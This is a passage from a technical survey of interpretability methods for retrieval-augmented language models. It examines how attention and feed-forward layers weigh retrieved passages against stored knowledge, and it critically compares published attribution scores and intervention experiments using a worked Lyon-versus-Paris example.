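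The four versions of the prompt allow a simple check. The agreeing and conflicting versions contain the same question, so any difference in the question's contribution must come from the city in the passage. Suppose the question contributed 0.45 toward "Lyon" in the conflicting version and 0.10 in the agreeing one. Swapping the city then accounts for 0.35 of the question's contribution, either through an indirect route or through a change in the attention weights. Relevance propagation is another solution. It traces relevance back through earlier layers to the original tokens, but it uses approximate rules to divide relevance at every non-linear step.

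Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, also compare runs, but they delete text instead of altering it. They remove one sentence at a time from the context and find the one whose removal changes the model's predictions most. They then run the model with and without that sentence and use the logit lens to read a prediction from each head's output. A head's score is the difference between its two predictions, summed over the tokens of the response. Because the whole model runs again without the sentence, the score includes information that reached the head through other positions.

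Their measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each of two probability distributions, $P$ and $Q$, with their average $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\Vert\, M) + \frac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, M)$$

The divergence is zero for identical distributions and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when they have nothing in common. If a head's reading gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.9 and "Paris" 0.1 with the sentence, and the reverse without it, the divergence is 0.53 bits. It would be the same if the two readings were swapped, so it shows that the sentence affected the head, but not which answer the sentence made more likely.

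The highest-scoring heads were mostly in the upper layers. When Li and colleagues masked the top ten, the model's predictions changed by an average of 2.23, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads. The random figure varied widely (reported spread 0.76), so the advantage is less decisive than it appears from the averages. The responses in these tests often paraphrased the context, so the result is relevant to paraphrasing, which the standard test for retrieval heads does not cover.

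The logit lens may also exaggerate weak heads. It usually normalises a vector before reading it, so shrinking a head's vector to one hundredth of its size would not change the reading. The head's direct contribution to the logit difference, by contrast, would shrink with the vector. Measuring how that contribution changes when the city in the passage changes would combine the strengths of both methods.

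Li and colleagues propose that if every sentence has a very small score, the system should report that it used no evidence from the context. That report could be wrong when the model has already stored the answer, because the prediction may hardly depend on a sentence even though attention heads copied from it.

The split by position can also wrongly attribute stored knowledge to the passage. This happens if an early FFN retrieves "Paris" at the company's name within the passage and a later head copies it from there. Comparing the agreeing and conflicting versions exposes much of this error, because the company's name is the same in both, so the FFN should retrieve much the same fact.

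## Measuring what feed-forward layers add from stored knowledge

In the worked example, FFN-2 contributes -0.9 to the logit difference, which moves the prediction toward "Paris". This signed direct contribution suits a conflict prompt because it shows which answer gained and by how much. But it requires two competing answers, and in a long response from an ordinary RAG system, nobody knows the competitor to each word in advance. Researchers have therefore developed scores that apply to any token.

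### The Parametric Knowledge Score

Sun and colleagues measure how much an FFN changes the model's provisional prediction. They apply the logit lens to the residual stream just before and just after the FFN, and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two readings:

$$\text{PKS}_i^l = \text{JSD}\left(q(x_i^{\text{mid},l}),\; q(x_i^{l})\right), \qquad q(x) = \text{softmax}\left(\text{LogitLens}(x)\right)$$

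With the scale held at 2, the probability of "Lyon" falls from 0.846 in the reading before FFN-2 to 0.690 in the reading after it. The divergence between the two readings is about 0.017 nats, out of a maximum of 0.69 nats (1 bit). It would be the same if the layer had raised "Lyon" from 0.690 to 0.846, so the divergence does not show which answer became more likely.

In practice the logit lens rescales each vector by its own size. If the shorter vector before FFN-2 has a scale of 1.7, the first reading becomes 0.881 and the score rises to 0.028, even though the FFN's output is the same. The lens's biases at early layers also affect the score.

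Because the divergence covers the whole vocabulary, it also includes changes unrelated to the choice between the two cities. Suppose the reading before an FFN gives "the" a probability of 0.6, "Lyon" 0.3 and "Paris" 0.1, and the reading after it gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. "Lyon" is three times as probable as "Paris" in both readings, so the layer has not shifted the balance between them. It still scores 0.086 nats, five times the score of FFN-2.

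Sun and colleagues computed the score for Llama 2 7B on the RAGTruth training data. In the later layers, the score was higher for responses with unsupported content than for supported ones, and it correlated positively with the hallucination label. They call the FFNs with strong correlations "Knowledge FFNs" and conclude that these layers add too much stored knowledge when the model departs from the passage. The differences look tiny (the published plot multiplies them by ten million), possibly because the calculation averages over the vocabulary instead of summing. Dividing 0.017 by Llama 2's 32,000 tokens gives about 0.0000005. Averaging would not affect comparisons within one model.

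Late FFNs change the prediction more in unsupported responses. Excess stored knowledge would explain this, but so would uncertainty, because a prediction is easier to change when attention has not settled it. Many of RAGTruth's errors also look like misreadings of the passage rather than conflicts with a fact stored in the weights.

The Knowledge FFNs scored lower on supported responses whose answers the model could also give without the documents than on unsupported ones. Sun and colleagues infer that these layers added less stored knowledge in those cases. But an equally strong recalled fact also gets a lower score when it agrees with what attention has already delivered. If FFN-2 had learned about the move and wrote +1.8 toward "Lyon" instead of -1.8, the probability would rise from 0.846 to 0.931 and the score would be 0.009 nats, about half what the layer gets for opposing the passage.

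### The length and direction of the update

Dassen and colleagues reject the Parametric Knowledge Score because they consider the logit lens unreliable. They measure the vector that the FFN adds, without translating it into words. Their parametric force score is its length, and their pathway alignment score is the cosine between it and the attention block's output in the same layer:

$$\text{PFS}^l = \lVert f^l \rVert, \qquad \text{PAS}^l = \frac{a^l \cdot f^l}{\lVert a^l \rVert\,\lVert f^l \rVert}$$

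They interpret a cosine near +1 as cooperation between the two blocks, one near 0 as unrelated activity, and one near -1 as the FFN negating the information from the context.

Both scores avoid the bias of the lens, but they discard the link to the answer. Suppose that the direction $v$, which separates "Lyon" from "Paris", has length one. Attention-2 writes +3.0 along it and 4.0 along a perpendicular direction that concerns, say, grammar. FFN-2 writes -1.8 along $v$ and 2.4 along the same perpendicular direction. Its force is 3.0, and its alignment with attention is

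$$\frac{3.0 \times (-1.8) + 4.0 \times 2.4}{5.0 \times 3.0} = 0.28$$

The two blocks push the output toward different cities, but their alignment is positive because the grammatical parts of what they write point in the same direction. If FFN-2 wrote +1.8 along $v$ instead, the alignment would rise to 1, but the force would still be 3.0.

An FFN update can be large without containing a fact. For example, the neurons that Baroni and colleagues found in GPT-2's last FFN write large vectors that mainly regulate confidence, and these would add to the parametric force. Force also depends on the overall size of a model's vectors. In the rescaled copy of the example model described earlier, every force score is five times larger, although the predictions are the same. The alignment score does not depend on vector size.

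Dassen and colleagues found that long FFN updates accompany correct citations, which conflicts with treating them as a sign of error. Their results for alignment are less consistent. In the 3-billion-parameter model, alignment was higher at correct citations. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the result depended on which classifier they had selected the features for. Alignment at correct citations was higher for two classifiers and lower for the third, which detected false citations best. They suggest that in the larger model the two blocks contribute distinct, orthogonal information. But a lower cosine is not necessarily close to zero, as orthogonality would require, and a result that changes direction with the choice of features is weak evidence that larger models work differently.

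### How late the prediction settles

LUMINA, the detector from Yeh and colleagues, uses a score for the whole stack of layers. Its information processing rate is high when the final prediction emerges late. Let $y$ be the model's most probable next token, $p(y)$ its final probability, $q_l$ the logit-lens reading after layer $l$, and $H$ the entropy, which is large when a reading is uncertain. Then

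$$R = \frac{\displaystyle\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l\left(1 - \min\left\{\frac{q_l(y)}{p(y)},\,1\right\}\right)}{\displaystyle\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} \frac{l}{H(q_l)}}$$

The numerator is the sum of how far each reading falls short of the final probability, with later layers weighted more heavily. The denominator grows when the intermediate readings are confident, which lowers the rate. Yeh and colleagues treat a high rate as a sign of heavy use of internal knowledge, reasoning that the layers are still adding information.

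The formula takes its readings after whole layers, so it cannot separate the effects of FFNs from those of attention. In the two-layer example, only the reading after layer 1 counts. With the scale held at 2, the probability of "Lyon" is 0.550 at that reading and 0.690 at the end, and the rate is 0.14. The rise is due to attention-2, which copied most of what it wrote from the passage. FFN-2 favored the memory answer and lowered the probability of "Lyon". If FFN-2 had written nothing, the final probability would have been 0.846, and the rate, which is supposed to measure the use of memory, would have risen to 0.24.

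| Measure | Value in the example | Does it show which answer gained? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution of FFN-2 | -0.9 | Yes, between the two chosen answers |
| Parametric Knowledge Score of FFN-2 | 0.017 nats | No |
| Parametric force of FFN-2 | 3.0 | No |
| Pathway alignment in layer 2 | 0.28 | No |
| Information processing rate of the model | 0.14 | No |

Yeh and colleagues point out that Sun and colleagues linked their scores to unsupported answers but not to the actual use of knowledge. Yeh and colleagues therefore tested predictions that should hold if their own measure is valid. One is that removing the documents should raise the rate, since the model then has only its weights to draw on. The rate rose in all four models they tested, with t-statistics from 91 to 109. The t-statistics are this large partly because the tests used more than 65,000 tokens. The average difference was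 at most about 0.4 standard deviations, and tokens from one response are not independent.

Another possible explanation for the result is that many words are harder to predict without documents to copy from, and may settle later for that reason. The other prediction was that writing a description from structured data would need more internal knowledge than summarising an article. The rate was higher for the descriptions, but the extra knowledge might concern phrasing more than facts.

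### Four combinations of component and source

Attention and feed-forward layers can each handle both stored knowledge and retrieved text, so even a perfect measure of what a feed-forward layer adds would not be a measure of stored knowledge.

| | Information from the passage | Stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Heads copy "Lyon" from the passage | Heads fetch "Paris" from the company's name, where earlier layers recalled it |
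| Feed-forward layers | FFNs transform the "Lyon" that attention delivered | FFNs retrieve "Paris" from their own weights |

Under the working hypothesis, the top-left and bottom-right cells account for nearly everything. The evidence for the top-left cell is strong. A small set of retrieval heads copies text out of long prompts. *HeadMem* cites *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* for the finding that these heads help cause the copying.

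The evidence for the stored-knowledge column comes mostly from questions without a passage. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J completed correctly. They blocked attention from the last position to particular tokens across 9 layers at a time in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J. Blocking the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the kind of fact requested therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject.

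They next multiplied the vector at the subject's last token by the output matrix, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share approached 50% in the upper layers, much higher than for the subject's initial token vectors. To find the source of these associations, they set either the attention outputs or the FFN outputs at that position to zero for ten consecutive layers, and found that the main source was the early FFNs.

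This supports the bottom-right cell, although words from a Wikipedia paragraph show association with a subject, not necessarily knowledge of a particular fact. But the same experiments also support the top-right cell. In about 70% of the predictions, upper attention layers extracted the answer, and the heads often stored the link between subject and answer in their own weights.

In the example, the question contributed +0.45 to attention-2's output. That could be the sum of +0.75 for "Lyon", copied indirectly from the passage, and -0.30 for "Paris", which FFN-1 recalled at the company's name. If so, the stored fact would not appear in any FFN measurement at the last position.

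Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, divided the direct contributions of attention heads by source token, mostly in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. In "subject heads", the subject tokens contribute at least ten times as much to the answer as the relation tokens do. These heads promote facts about the subject whether or not they are relevant to the prompt. For example, given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one raises the score of "basketball". In "relation heads", the ratio is reversed, and they promote many answers of the right type, such as a range of countries, regardless of the subject. "Mixed heads" do both. The right answer gets the highest score because it is the only one that all of these contributions favour.

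In this account, FFNs partly serve to promote many answers of the right type. An FFN at the end of "The head office is in" might raise the logit of every city name. If it raised them all equally, the logit difference between "Lyon" and "Paris" would stay the same, but the Parametric Knowledge Score would increase. The FFN may also raise "Paris" more than "Lyon" after any sentence about a head office. In that case, its contribution of -0.9 to the logit difference reflects a general expectation about French companies, and the model may have stored nothing about this one.

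More recent work suggests that the table is incomplete. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate a stored fact from the internal signal for retrieving it. They asked Qwen2.5-3B which continent a country is in and compared the vectors at the end of the prompt for pairs of countries such as Kenya and China. They removed two parts of the difference between the vectors: the part that distinguished Africa from Asia, and a part associated with choosing between items in the prompt. They then reversed what remained of the difference in one of the two vectors and ran the later layers.

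At some layers, this changed both the answer and the continent information that later layers produced. The remaining difference seems to help specify which fact to retrieve. A component that writes this kind of request can strongly affect the answer without adding the fact itself. But the pattern may not be general. In related tests with paired countries, the stages partly overlapped in Gemma, and the request had no sustained effect in Llama.

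### Feed-forward layers that process the passage

The bottom-left cell, where an FFN processes information that attention has already delivered, is the least studied. *LFD* (2025), which proposes a method for making models use retrieved text more, compares hidden states and attention across altered versions of the context. In a 32-layer model, layers 15 to 26 responded most to the retrieved information. Layers 27 to 32 appeared to draw more on stored knowledge, but *LFD* acknowledges that they may be processing information already captured from the context.

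Some systems deliberately put retrieved text into the FFNs. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) examines a design that converts retrieved passages into small, temporary updates to the model's weights. The retrieved facts then act through the FFNs, so a score that attributes all FFN contributions to training memory would wrongly count them as stored knowledge.

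The most direct experiments on FFNs in RAG are those of Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*. Instead of measuring what an FFN writes, they count the share of its neurons that are active. In the key-value notation, for an FFN with $n$ neurons,

$$R^l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[m_u > 0\right]$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the coefficient $m_u$ is positive and 0 otherwise. A barely active neuron counts as much as a strongly active one, whatever either of them writes.

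In Llama-3-8B, this ratio was higher for unfaithful answers than for faithful ones in layers 20 to 29. Huang and colleagues conclude that excessive activation there makes the model rely on stored knowledge. This is hard to accept because of how they built the dataset. They asked each question five times without a passage and kept the most frequent answer if it appeared at least three times. That answer counted as unfaithful if GPT-4o and another model both judged that it conflicted with the passage.

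Both groups therefore consist of answers from memory, and they differ in whether the remembered answer matched the passage. Higher activation in one group cannot show that its answers relied more on memory. It might reflect less familiar facts, or a conflict between the answer and a passage in the prompt.

Their suppression experiments are more informative. They chose the eight FFNs with the largest gaps in activation, set their outputs to zero, and trained the model further to use retrieved text. For comparison, they suppressed other parts of the model and applied the same training. They tested each version on questions where the model's closed-book answer was wrong and the passage gave the right one.

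| Suppressed part, all with further training | Context answers (%) | Memory answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.47 | 7.01 |
| The eight selected FFNs | 69.54 | 6.18 |
| Attention in the same layers | 68.35 | 6.81 |
| Randomly chosen FFNs | 67.65 | 7.20 |
| FFNs in the bottom layers | 62.29 | 7.15 |

Suppressing the selected FFNs reduced memory answers by 0.83 percentage points without reducing context answers, while suppressing attention or random FFNs gave worse results. This is modest evidence that the selected layers favour stored knowledge. Suppressing the bottom FFNs reduced context answers by 7 points but did not reduce memory answers. The model evidently needs those layers to use the passage, though it may need them to process any text. Context answers also fell sharply when Huang and colleagues suppressed ten or more of the highest-ranked FFNs. They acknowledge that suppressing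 so many may interfere with functions other than storing knowledge.

Suppression without further training had mixed results. Context answers rose from 63.4% to 68.6%, and memory answers fell from 10.9% to 6.3%. But Huang and colleagues also found that, with the passage in the prompt, the perplexity of the correct answer rose from 7.4 to 46.9, meaning the model assigned it a lower probability. The average similarity between the responses and the context answer also fell, from 0.81 to 0.63.

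If the suppressed FFNs had only been supplying a rival answer, suppressing them should have made the correct answer more probable, but they seem to have been helping to produce the correct answer too. The results may be compatible, because a clumsy response can still contain the right name and count as a context answer. In their appendix, Huang and colleagues also describe faithful answers as more probable under suppression in one paragraph and slightly less probable in another.

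Most of the full method's benefit probably comes from the training. On ConFiQA, a benchmark with deliberately altered facts, the full method raised the share of answers that followed the context from 22.5% to 69.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning without suppression reached 67.1%.

### Do late layers return to stored knowledge?

A comparison of whole residual-stream states also supports the idea that late layers favour memory. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) tested three models, with 17 to 80 billion parameters, on questions from four datasets. Each prompt contained either a relevant document, a distracting one on a similar subject, a random one, or no document. They recorded the vector at the last position after each layer and used principal component analysis to plot the vectors along the two directions in which they varied most.

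In Llama 4 on TriviaQA, the vectors for prompts with random documents had separated from the others by layer 23. Those for relevant and distracting documents remained mixed until about layer 35. The vectors for relevant documents then moved toward those for prompts without a document, and the two groups were close by layer 46. Yeh and Li found the same convergence in models without instruction tuning, and concluded that late layers increasingly emphasise stored knowledge and weaken the document's influence.

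For questions the model can answer on its own, the similarity between the vectors has a simpler explanation. The final vector encodes the next token, so two prompts that lead to the same answer should produce similar vectors, whether the answer comes from memory or a document. The hard questions, which the model answered wrongly without a document, are a better test. Adding a relevant document moved their vectors only a little too, yet Gemma 3 then answered 65.2% of the hard TriviaQA questions correctly. The document clearly changed those answers, so closeness in the plot is poor evidence that the model relied mainly on memory. The plot's two dimensions may mostly separate answering from declining to answer and hide the difference between one name and another. The plots also combine the effects of attention and FFNs, so they cannot show how much each contributed to the convergence.

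### Comparing the same layer under a neutral passage

A researcher can partly separate the two cells in the feed-forward row by running the same question with a neutral passage, one that says nothing about the head office. Suppose FFN-2's raw contribution is -1.8 with the real passage and -1.1 with the neutral one. Then

$$-1.8 = -1.1 + (-0.7)$$

The layer would have favoured "Paris" by 1.1 regardless of the passage, and the remaining -0.7 depends on it. LUMINA uses similar logic to compare retrieved and random documents, but applies it to the model's output instead of a single layer.

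The -0.7 need not be information from the passage, since it favors "Paris" and the passage gives "Lyon". The passage may have mentioned the company often enough to trigger stronger recall, or FFN-2 may be moderating a prediction that attention had made too confident. The -1.1 also need not be a stored fact about this company, which can be tested by replacing the company with an invented one. If FFN-2 still contributes -0.4 with the neutral passage, only the remaining -0.7 is specific to the real company.

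The final scale can also differ between the runs. If it is 2 with the real passage and 1.6 with the neutral one, the direct contributions are -0.90 and -0.69, a difference of -0.21. If the scale had stayed at 2, the difference would have been -0.35. Reporting raw contributions alongside the scaled ones lets readers see the effect of the scale change.

The choice of neutral passage matters because an unrelated passage can make the model decline to answer. Yeh and Li found that random documents moved the final vectors further from the no-document state than relevant ones did, because instruction-tuned models tended to stop answering. With a random document, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 declined to answer 97.6% of the TriviaQA questions that it could answer without a document, compared with 3.8% for the base model. With a distracting document, the tuned model declined 61.8%. A neutral run may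 therefore show how FFN-2 behaves when the model is about to decline. Ending the prompt with "The head office is in" should reduce this problem, and so should keeping the original passage and replacing only the sentence about the location. Trying several neutral passages would show how stable the -1.1 is.

This subtraction works only with signed contributions. If FFN-2 lowered the probability of "Lyon" from 0.846 to 0.690 with the real passage and raised it from 0.690 to 0.846 with the neutral one, its Parametric Knowledge Score would be 0.017 both times. The difference would be zero even though the layer's effect had reversed.

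## Testing the scores by changing the model's internal states

Subtracting one run from another shows how a component's output varies with the passage, but not whether that variation affects the answer. To test this, a researcher can change the component's output during a run, let all later layers recompute, and compare the answer with that of the unchanged run. The difference is the component's total effect, including the effects through later blocks that direct logit attribution omits.

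The interventions below run from the crudest to the most careful.

| Intervention | Replacement value | What stays fixed | Suitable control | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Zero, or the component's average output over other prompts | The prompt and all earlier layers | Equally many random components from the same layers | Change in accuracy or in the answer's probability |
| Attention blocking | Zero weight on the passage, with the other weights enlarged to add up to one | What other positions have already taken from the passage | Blocking other text that gets as much attention | Fall in the answer's probability |
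| Scaling | The original output times a constant | The direction of the output | A component whose output changes by the same length | Change in probability or loss |
| Activation patching | The value from a matched run | Everything in the prompt except one chosen difference | Patching along unrelated directions | Share of the difference between the two runs that the patch reproduces |

### Removing a component

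In the worked example, attention-1 has a direct contribution of +0.3, but attention-2 may depend on the company's name that attention-1 brought to the last position. Suppose that setting attention-1's output to zero prevents attention-2 from finding the right sentence, so that attention-2 writes +1.0 toward "Lyon" instead of +3.0. If nothing else changes, the raw total falls from 1.6 to -1.0 and the logit difference from 0.8 to -0.5, so the model answers "Paris". Attention-1's total effect is 1.3, more than four times its direct contribution.

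Replacing a component's output with zero is convenient but arbitrary, because later layers may rely on something the component writes for almost every prompt. Mean ablation avoids this by substituting the component's average output over other prompts. Suppose FFN-2 writes -0.7 on average for questions about other French companies. Replacing its -1.8 with -0.7 raises the logit difference by 0.55, while replacing it with zero raises it by 0.9. The 0.55 is closer to what the layer added about this particular company, because the average output preserves the general expectation of "Paris".

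Removing almost any part of a model does some damage, so the effect of removing selected parts needs to be compared with a baseline. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) zeroed up to 800 selected attention heads and compared the effect with zeroing the same number of random heads. It used 1,000 predictions that the model had originally got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong. Including the wrong predictions helps because indiscriminate damage can easily spoil a correct answer but will seldom fix an incorrect one.

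*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024), an early application to conflicts between sources, identified "memory heads" and "context heads" in the later layers. Pruning context heads increased models' use of memory by 44.0%, and pruning memory heads increased their use of the context by 38.5%.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that this division depends on the prompt. They asked a Gemma model for capital cities under three conditions: with no conflict, after one false sentence, and after a coherent paragraph supporting the false answer. They then zeroed the attention block, the FFN or both in one layer at a time. Nearly every removal made the memory answer less probable when there was no conflict, but more probable after the paragraph. Only six of the model's 26 attention blocks and one of its 26 FFNs made the memory answer more probable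 in all three conditions when removed.

They suggest that a component's role depends on what earlier layers pass to it, but general damage to the model could explain part of the pattern. After the model read the conflicting paragraph, the memory answer started at a probability of about 0.03, so it could rise much more than it could fall. Without a conflict, it could fall much further. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends logit differences partly for this reason.

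Li, Chen and Tong removed heads one at a time and measured the change in the probability of the context answer. After a single false sentence, the four removals with the largest increases raised it by 0.11 to 0.18. After the paragraph, removing two of these heads still raised it, by 0.04 and 0.08, but removing the other two lowered it by 0.17 and 0.13. A head labelled using one type of conflict may therefore need the opposite label for another.

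### Blocking attention to the passage

Ablating a head removes everything it copied, including material from the question. Attention blocking removes only what the head would have taken from the passage. Before the softmax, the researcher sets the attention scores from the last position to every passage token to minus infinity, or to the most negative number the computer can represent. The weights become

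$$a'_{i,j} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \in C \\[4pt] \dfrac{a_{i,j}}{1 - A_C} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $C$ is the set of passage positions and $A_C$ is the attention they received.

In the example, attention-2 put 0.25 of its weight on the passage, 0.15 on the question and 0.60 on the first token. After blocking, the question gets 0.20 and the first token 0.80. The question's raw contribution grows from 0.45 to 0.60, and the block's total falls by 2.34, from 3.00 to about 0.66. Because the other weights grew, this drop slightly understates the passage's contribution of 2.50, and it could understate it more in a head without a strong sink.

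*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) applied this procedure to a different kind of text, an empty block reserved for the model's reasoning. The researchers selected heads by their attention to the block, which does not depend on the outcome. For comparison, they averaged the effect of blocking the text in five random sets of heads. However, about 91% of heads put less than 1% of their attention on the block, so blocking it in random heads changes very little. For a retrieved passage, a stricter control would keep the same heads and block other text that receives as much attention.

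Blocking attention only from the last position also leaves indirect routes open. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which applies the method to steps in a model's reasoning, acknowledges that it neglects what the blocked text has already passed to later positions. These indirect effects can be large. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) tested 21 models on multiple-choice questions with the context first and the answer options last. When the researchers stopped the options from attending to the context and left all other attention unchanged, average accuracy fell by 26.8 percentage points, to 42.5%, even though later positions could still attend to the context directly. Evidently, much of the information the models used from the context reached those positions through the options.

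Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, were among the first to apply attention blocking to RAG. They had GPT-4 write a short passage for each of 1,209 factual queries, with the answer appearing once. Blocking the last position's attention to the answer lowered the answer's probability by about 20% in Llama-2 7B and 25% in Phi-2. Blocking attention to the subject in the question lowered it by less than 5%. They conclude that models rely mainly on the passage and make minimal use of stored knowledge.

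The first result is good evidence that the passage matters, but the second is weaker evidence that memory doesn't. The passage also discusses the subject, so the model could retrieve the stored fact there instead of in the question. Because the passages gave the correct answer, the model could also have produced the same word from memory when the researchers blocked the copy in the passage. Most of the answer's probability survived the blocking, which could reflect stored knowledge, an indirect route from the passage, or both. Testing passages that contradict the stored fact would help separate these explanations.

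### Scaling outputs and the test of ReDeEP

Scaling multiplies a component's output by a constant $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha$ to zero ablates the component, while a value above one strengthens its output. If nothing else changes, scaling a component with direct contribution $c$ changes the logit difference by $(\alpha - 1)c$.

Sun and colleagues used scaling and randomised attention to test whether their copying heads and Knowledge FFNs cause unsupported answers.

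1. They took the 32 heads with the highest copying scores and replaced the attention scores with random draws from a standard normal distribution before applying the softmax.
2. For comparison, they did the same to the nearest other heads in the same layers.
3. They multiplied the outputs of the five FFNs most strongly associated with unsupported answers by ten, and did the same to nearby FFNs.
4. They measured how much each change increased the loss on supported responses. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens, so a higher loss means the model finds the response harder to produce.

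Both selected groups had a significantly larger effect than their controls. This is evidence only that the selected heads matter more than their neighbours for producing supported responses, and that amplifying the selected FFNs interferes with those responses more than amplifying the control FFNs. The controls came from the same or adjacent layers, which rules out depth as the main explanation.

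The interventions differ from anything that happens when a model neglects a passage. Random scores spread attention almost evenly over the prompt. In a 500-token prompt with a 400-token passage, a head like attention-2 would go from putting 25% of its attention on the passage to roughly 80%, while its weight on the first token would drop from 60% to a fraction of a percent. A head that had contributed little because of its attention sink would start adding an average of unrelated words to the model's internal state. The loss could therefore rise because of what the head adds as well as what it stops copying.

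Multiplying an FFN by ten is similarly drastic. FFN-2 would write -18 instead of -1.8, and the logit difference would fall from 0.8 to -7.3 if the final scale stayed at 2. At that strength, an FFN that wrote only grammatical information could also ruin the response. Comparing layers this way is also not quite fair, because multiplying a longer vector by ten adds more. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, a study of why models favour certain numbers, Huang and Liu (2026) point out that control neurons with equally large weights may still write vectors of different lengths, so they also used controls that matched the vector actually written. A matched control for a Knowledge FFN would amplify a neighbouring layer until it added a vector of the same length.

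A larger gap is that the outcome measure doesn't show what replaced the supported response. Higher loss on that response shows only that it became less likely. The model could have moved toward a remembered answer, a misreading of the passage or nonsense. If the Knowledge FFNs inject stored facts, amplifying them moderately should make "Paris" more likely and "Lyon" less likely in conflict prompts, and should have no such effect in prompts about invented companies. The experiment did not measure this.

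It also tested components rather than the External Context Score and Parametric Knowledge Score, which vary from run to run. A layer can have an important effect on the answer while its score changes for unrelated reasons. Validating the scores would require changing how much the model uses each source and checking that the scores change accordingly.

Sun and colleagues also tested a gentler intervention intended to reduce unsupported content. When their detector flagged a token, they multiplied the copying heads' outputs by a constant above one and the Knowledge FFNs' outputs by a constant below one. GPT-4o compared the resulting answers with the originals and judged that the intervention worked to some extent. This is better evidence that adjusting these components helps control the output, but it does not show that the FFNs had been supplying remembered facts.

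### Patching from a matched run

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its internal values, runs it on a second prompt, and then repeats the second run with one saved value inserted. The inserted value comes from another run of the same model, so it is at least one that the component can produce. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) treats activation patching as the same method as causal mediation analysis, a framework from statistics.

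Suppose the logit difference between "Lyon" and "Paris" is 0.8 in the conflicting version and -2.0 in the agreeing version, so swapping the city in the passage changes the logit difference by 2.8. Suppose also that Attention-2, which writes +3.0 in the conflicting run, writes -1.0 in the agreeing one. If the scale and FFN-2's output stay the same, replacing the -1.0 with +3.0 in the agreeing run raises the raw total by 4.0 and the logit difference by 2.0. Attention-2 alone therefore reproduces 2.0 of the 2.8, or 71%.

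Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, define these two quantities as the total effect and the indirect effect:

$$\text{TE} = Y(X{=}1) - Y(X{=}0), \qquad \text{IE} = Y(X{=}0,\, M(X{=}1)) - Y(X{=}0)$$

Here $X$ is 0 for the original passage and 1 for the altered one, and $M$ is the internal value under study. The outcome $Y$ is the log of the ratio of the altered answer's probability to the true answer's. For single-token answers, this equals the logit difference.

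The direction of patching determines whether it tests sufficiency or necessity. *How to use and interpret activation patching* explains that a value is sufficient for a behaviour if inserting it restores the behaviour, and necessary if replacing it destroys the behaviour. If two heads both copy "Lyon", each might be sufficient on its own, in which case neither is necessary.

The choice of second prompt also matters. Many studies create it by adding random noise to the vectors of certain words. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that conclusions can depend on the corruption method and outcome measure, and suggests that some kinds of corruption may push a model outside its normal range. It recommends replacing words with similar ones instead. Everything else in the two prompts should match. In *Memory vs. Context?*, rewording the question alone changed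 the rate of memory answers by up to 95 percentage points. Inserting 128 tokens of unrelated prose between the false statement and the question raised the rate of context answers in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model from 29% to 93%. A patch between badly matched prompts could easily measure one of these effects instead of the intended one.

Wadhwa and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they used noise to measure stored knowledge. When the prompt had no passage, they added noise to the subject and then restored the FFN outputs at the subject's last token, which raised the answer's probability by 0.2. With a passage, the same restoration raised it by only 0.0375. They take this fivefold drop as evidence that the model uses its memory less when it has a passage. But with a passage they added noise to both the passage and the subject, so the prompt was much more damaged when they restored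 the outputs. The experiment also used only 50 examples. A companion paper, *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), found a similar reduction with over 1,200 examples, but the larger sample does not resolve the difference in noise.

Farahani and Johansson changed only the answer in passages such as "The capital of Sweden is Stockholm", which kept their prompts closely matched. They studied ATLAS, a retrieval model with an encoder that processes the passage and a decoder that generates the answer. They used only questions that ATLAS answered correctly both with and without a passage. The model mostly followed the altered passage. Patching had the largest effect at the answer's tokens in the passage, where patching FFN outputs had a larger effect than patching attention outputs.

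Farahani and Johansson then patched in the whole hidden state at a token while holding the FFN outputs at their values from the unpatched run. The effect fell substantially, especially in the middle layers. They suggest that FFNs translate the answer into a form that the decoder can use. The experiment does not test that explanation directly, but it shows that FFNs help carry information from the passage, contrary to the working hypothesis. The pattern may differ in decoder-only models because they have no separate encoder.

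### A direction that controls the choice of source

Patching can also help find where a model switches between retrieved text and stored knowledge. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) built pairs of prompts with the same false passage and the same question. One prompt included an instruction to use only the passage, and the other included an instruction to ignore it. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on this task and patched attention outputs at the last position from one prompt into the other.

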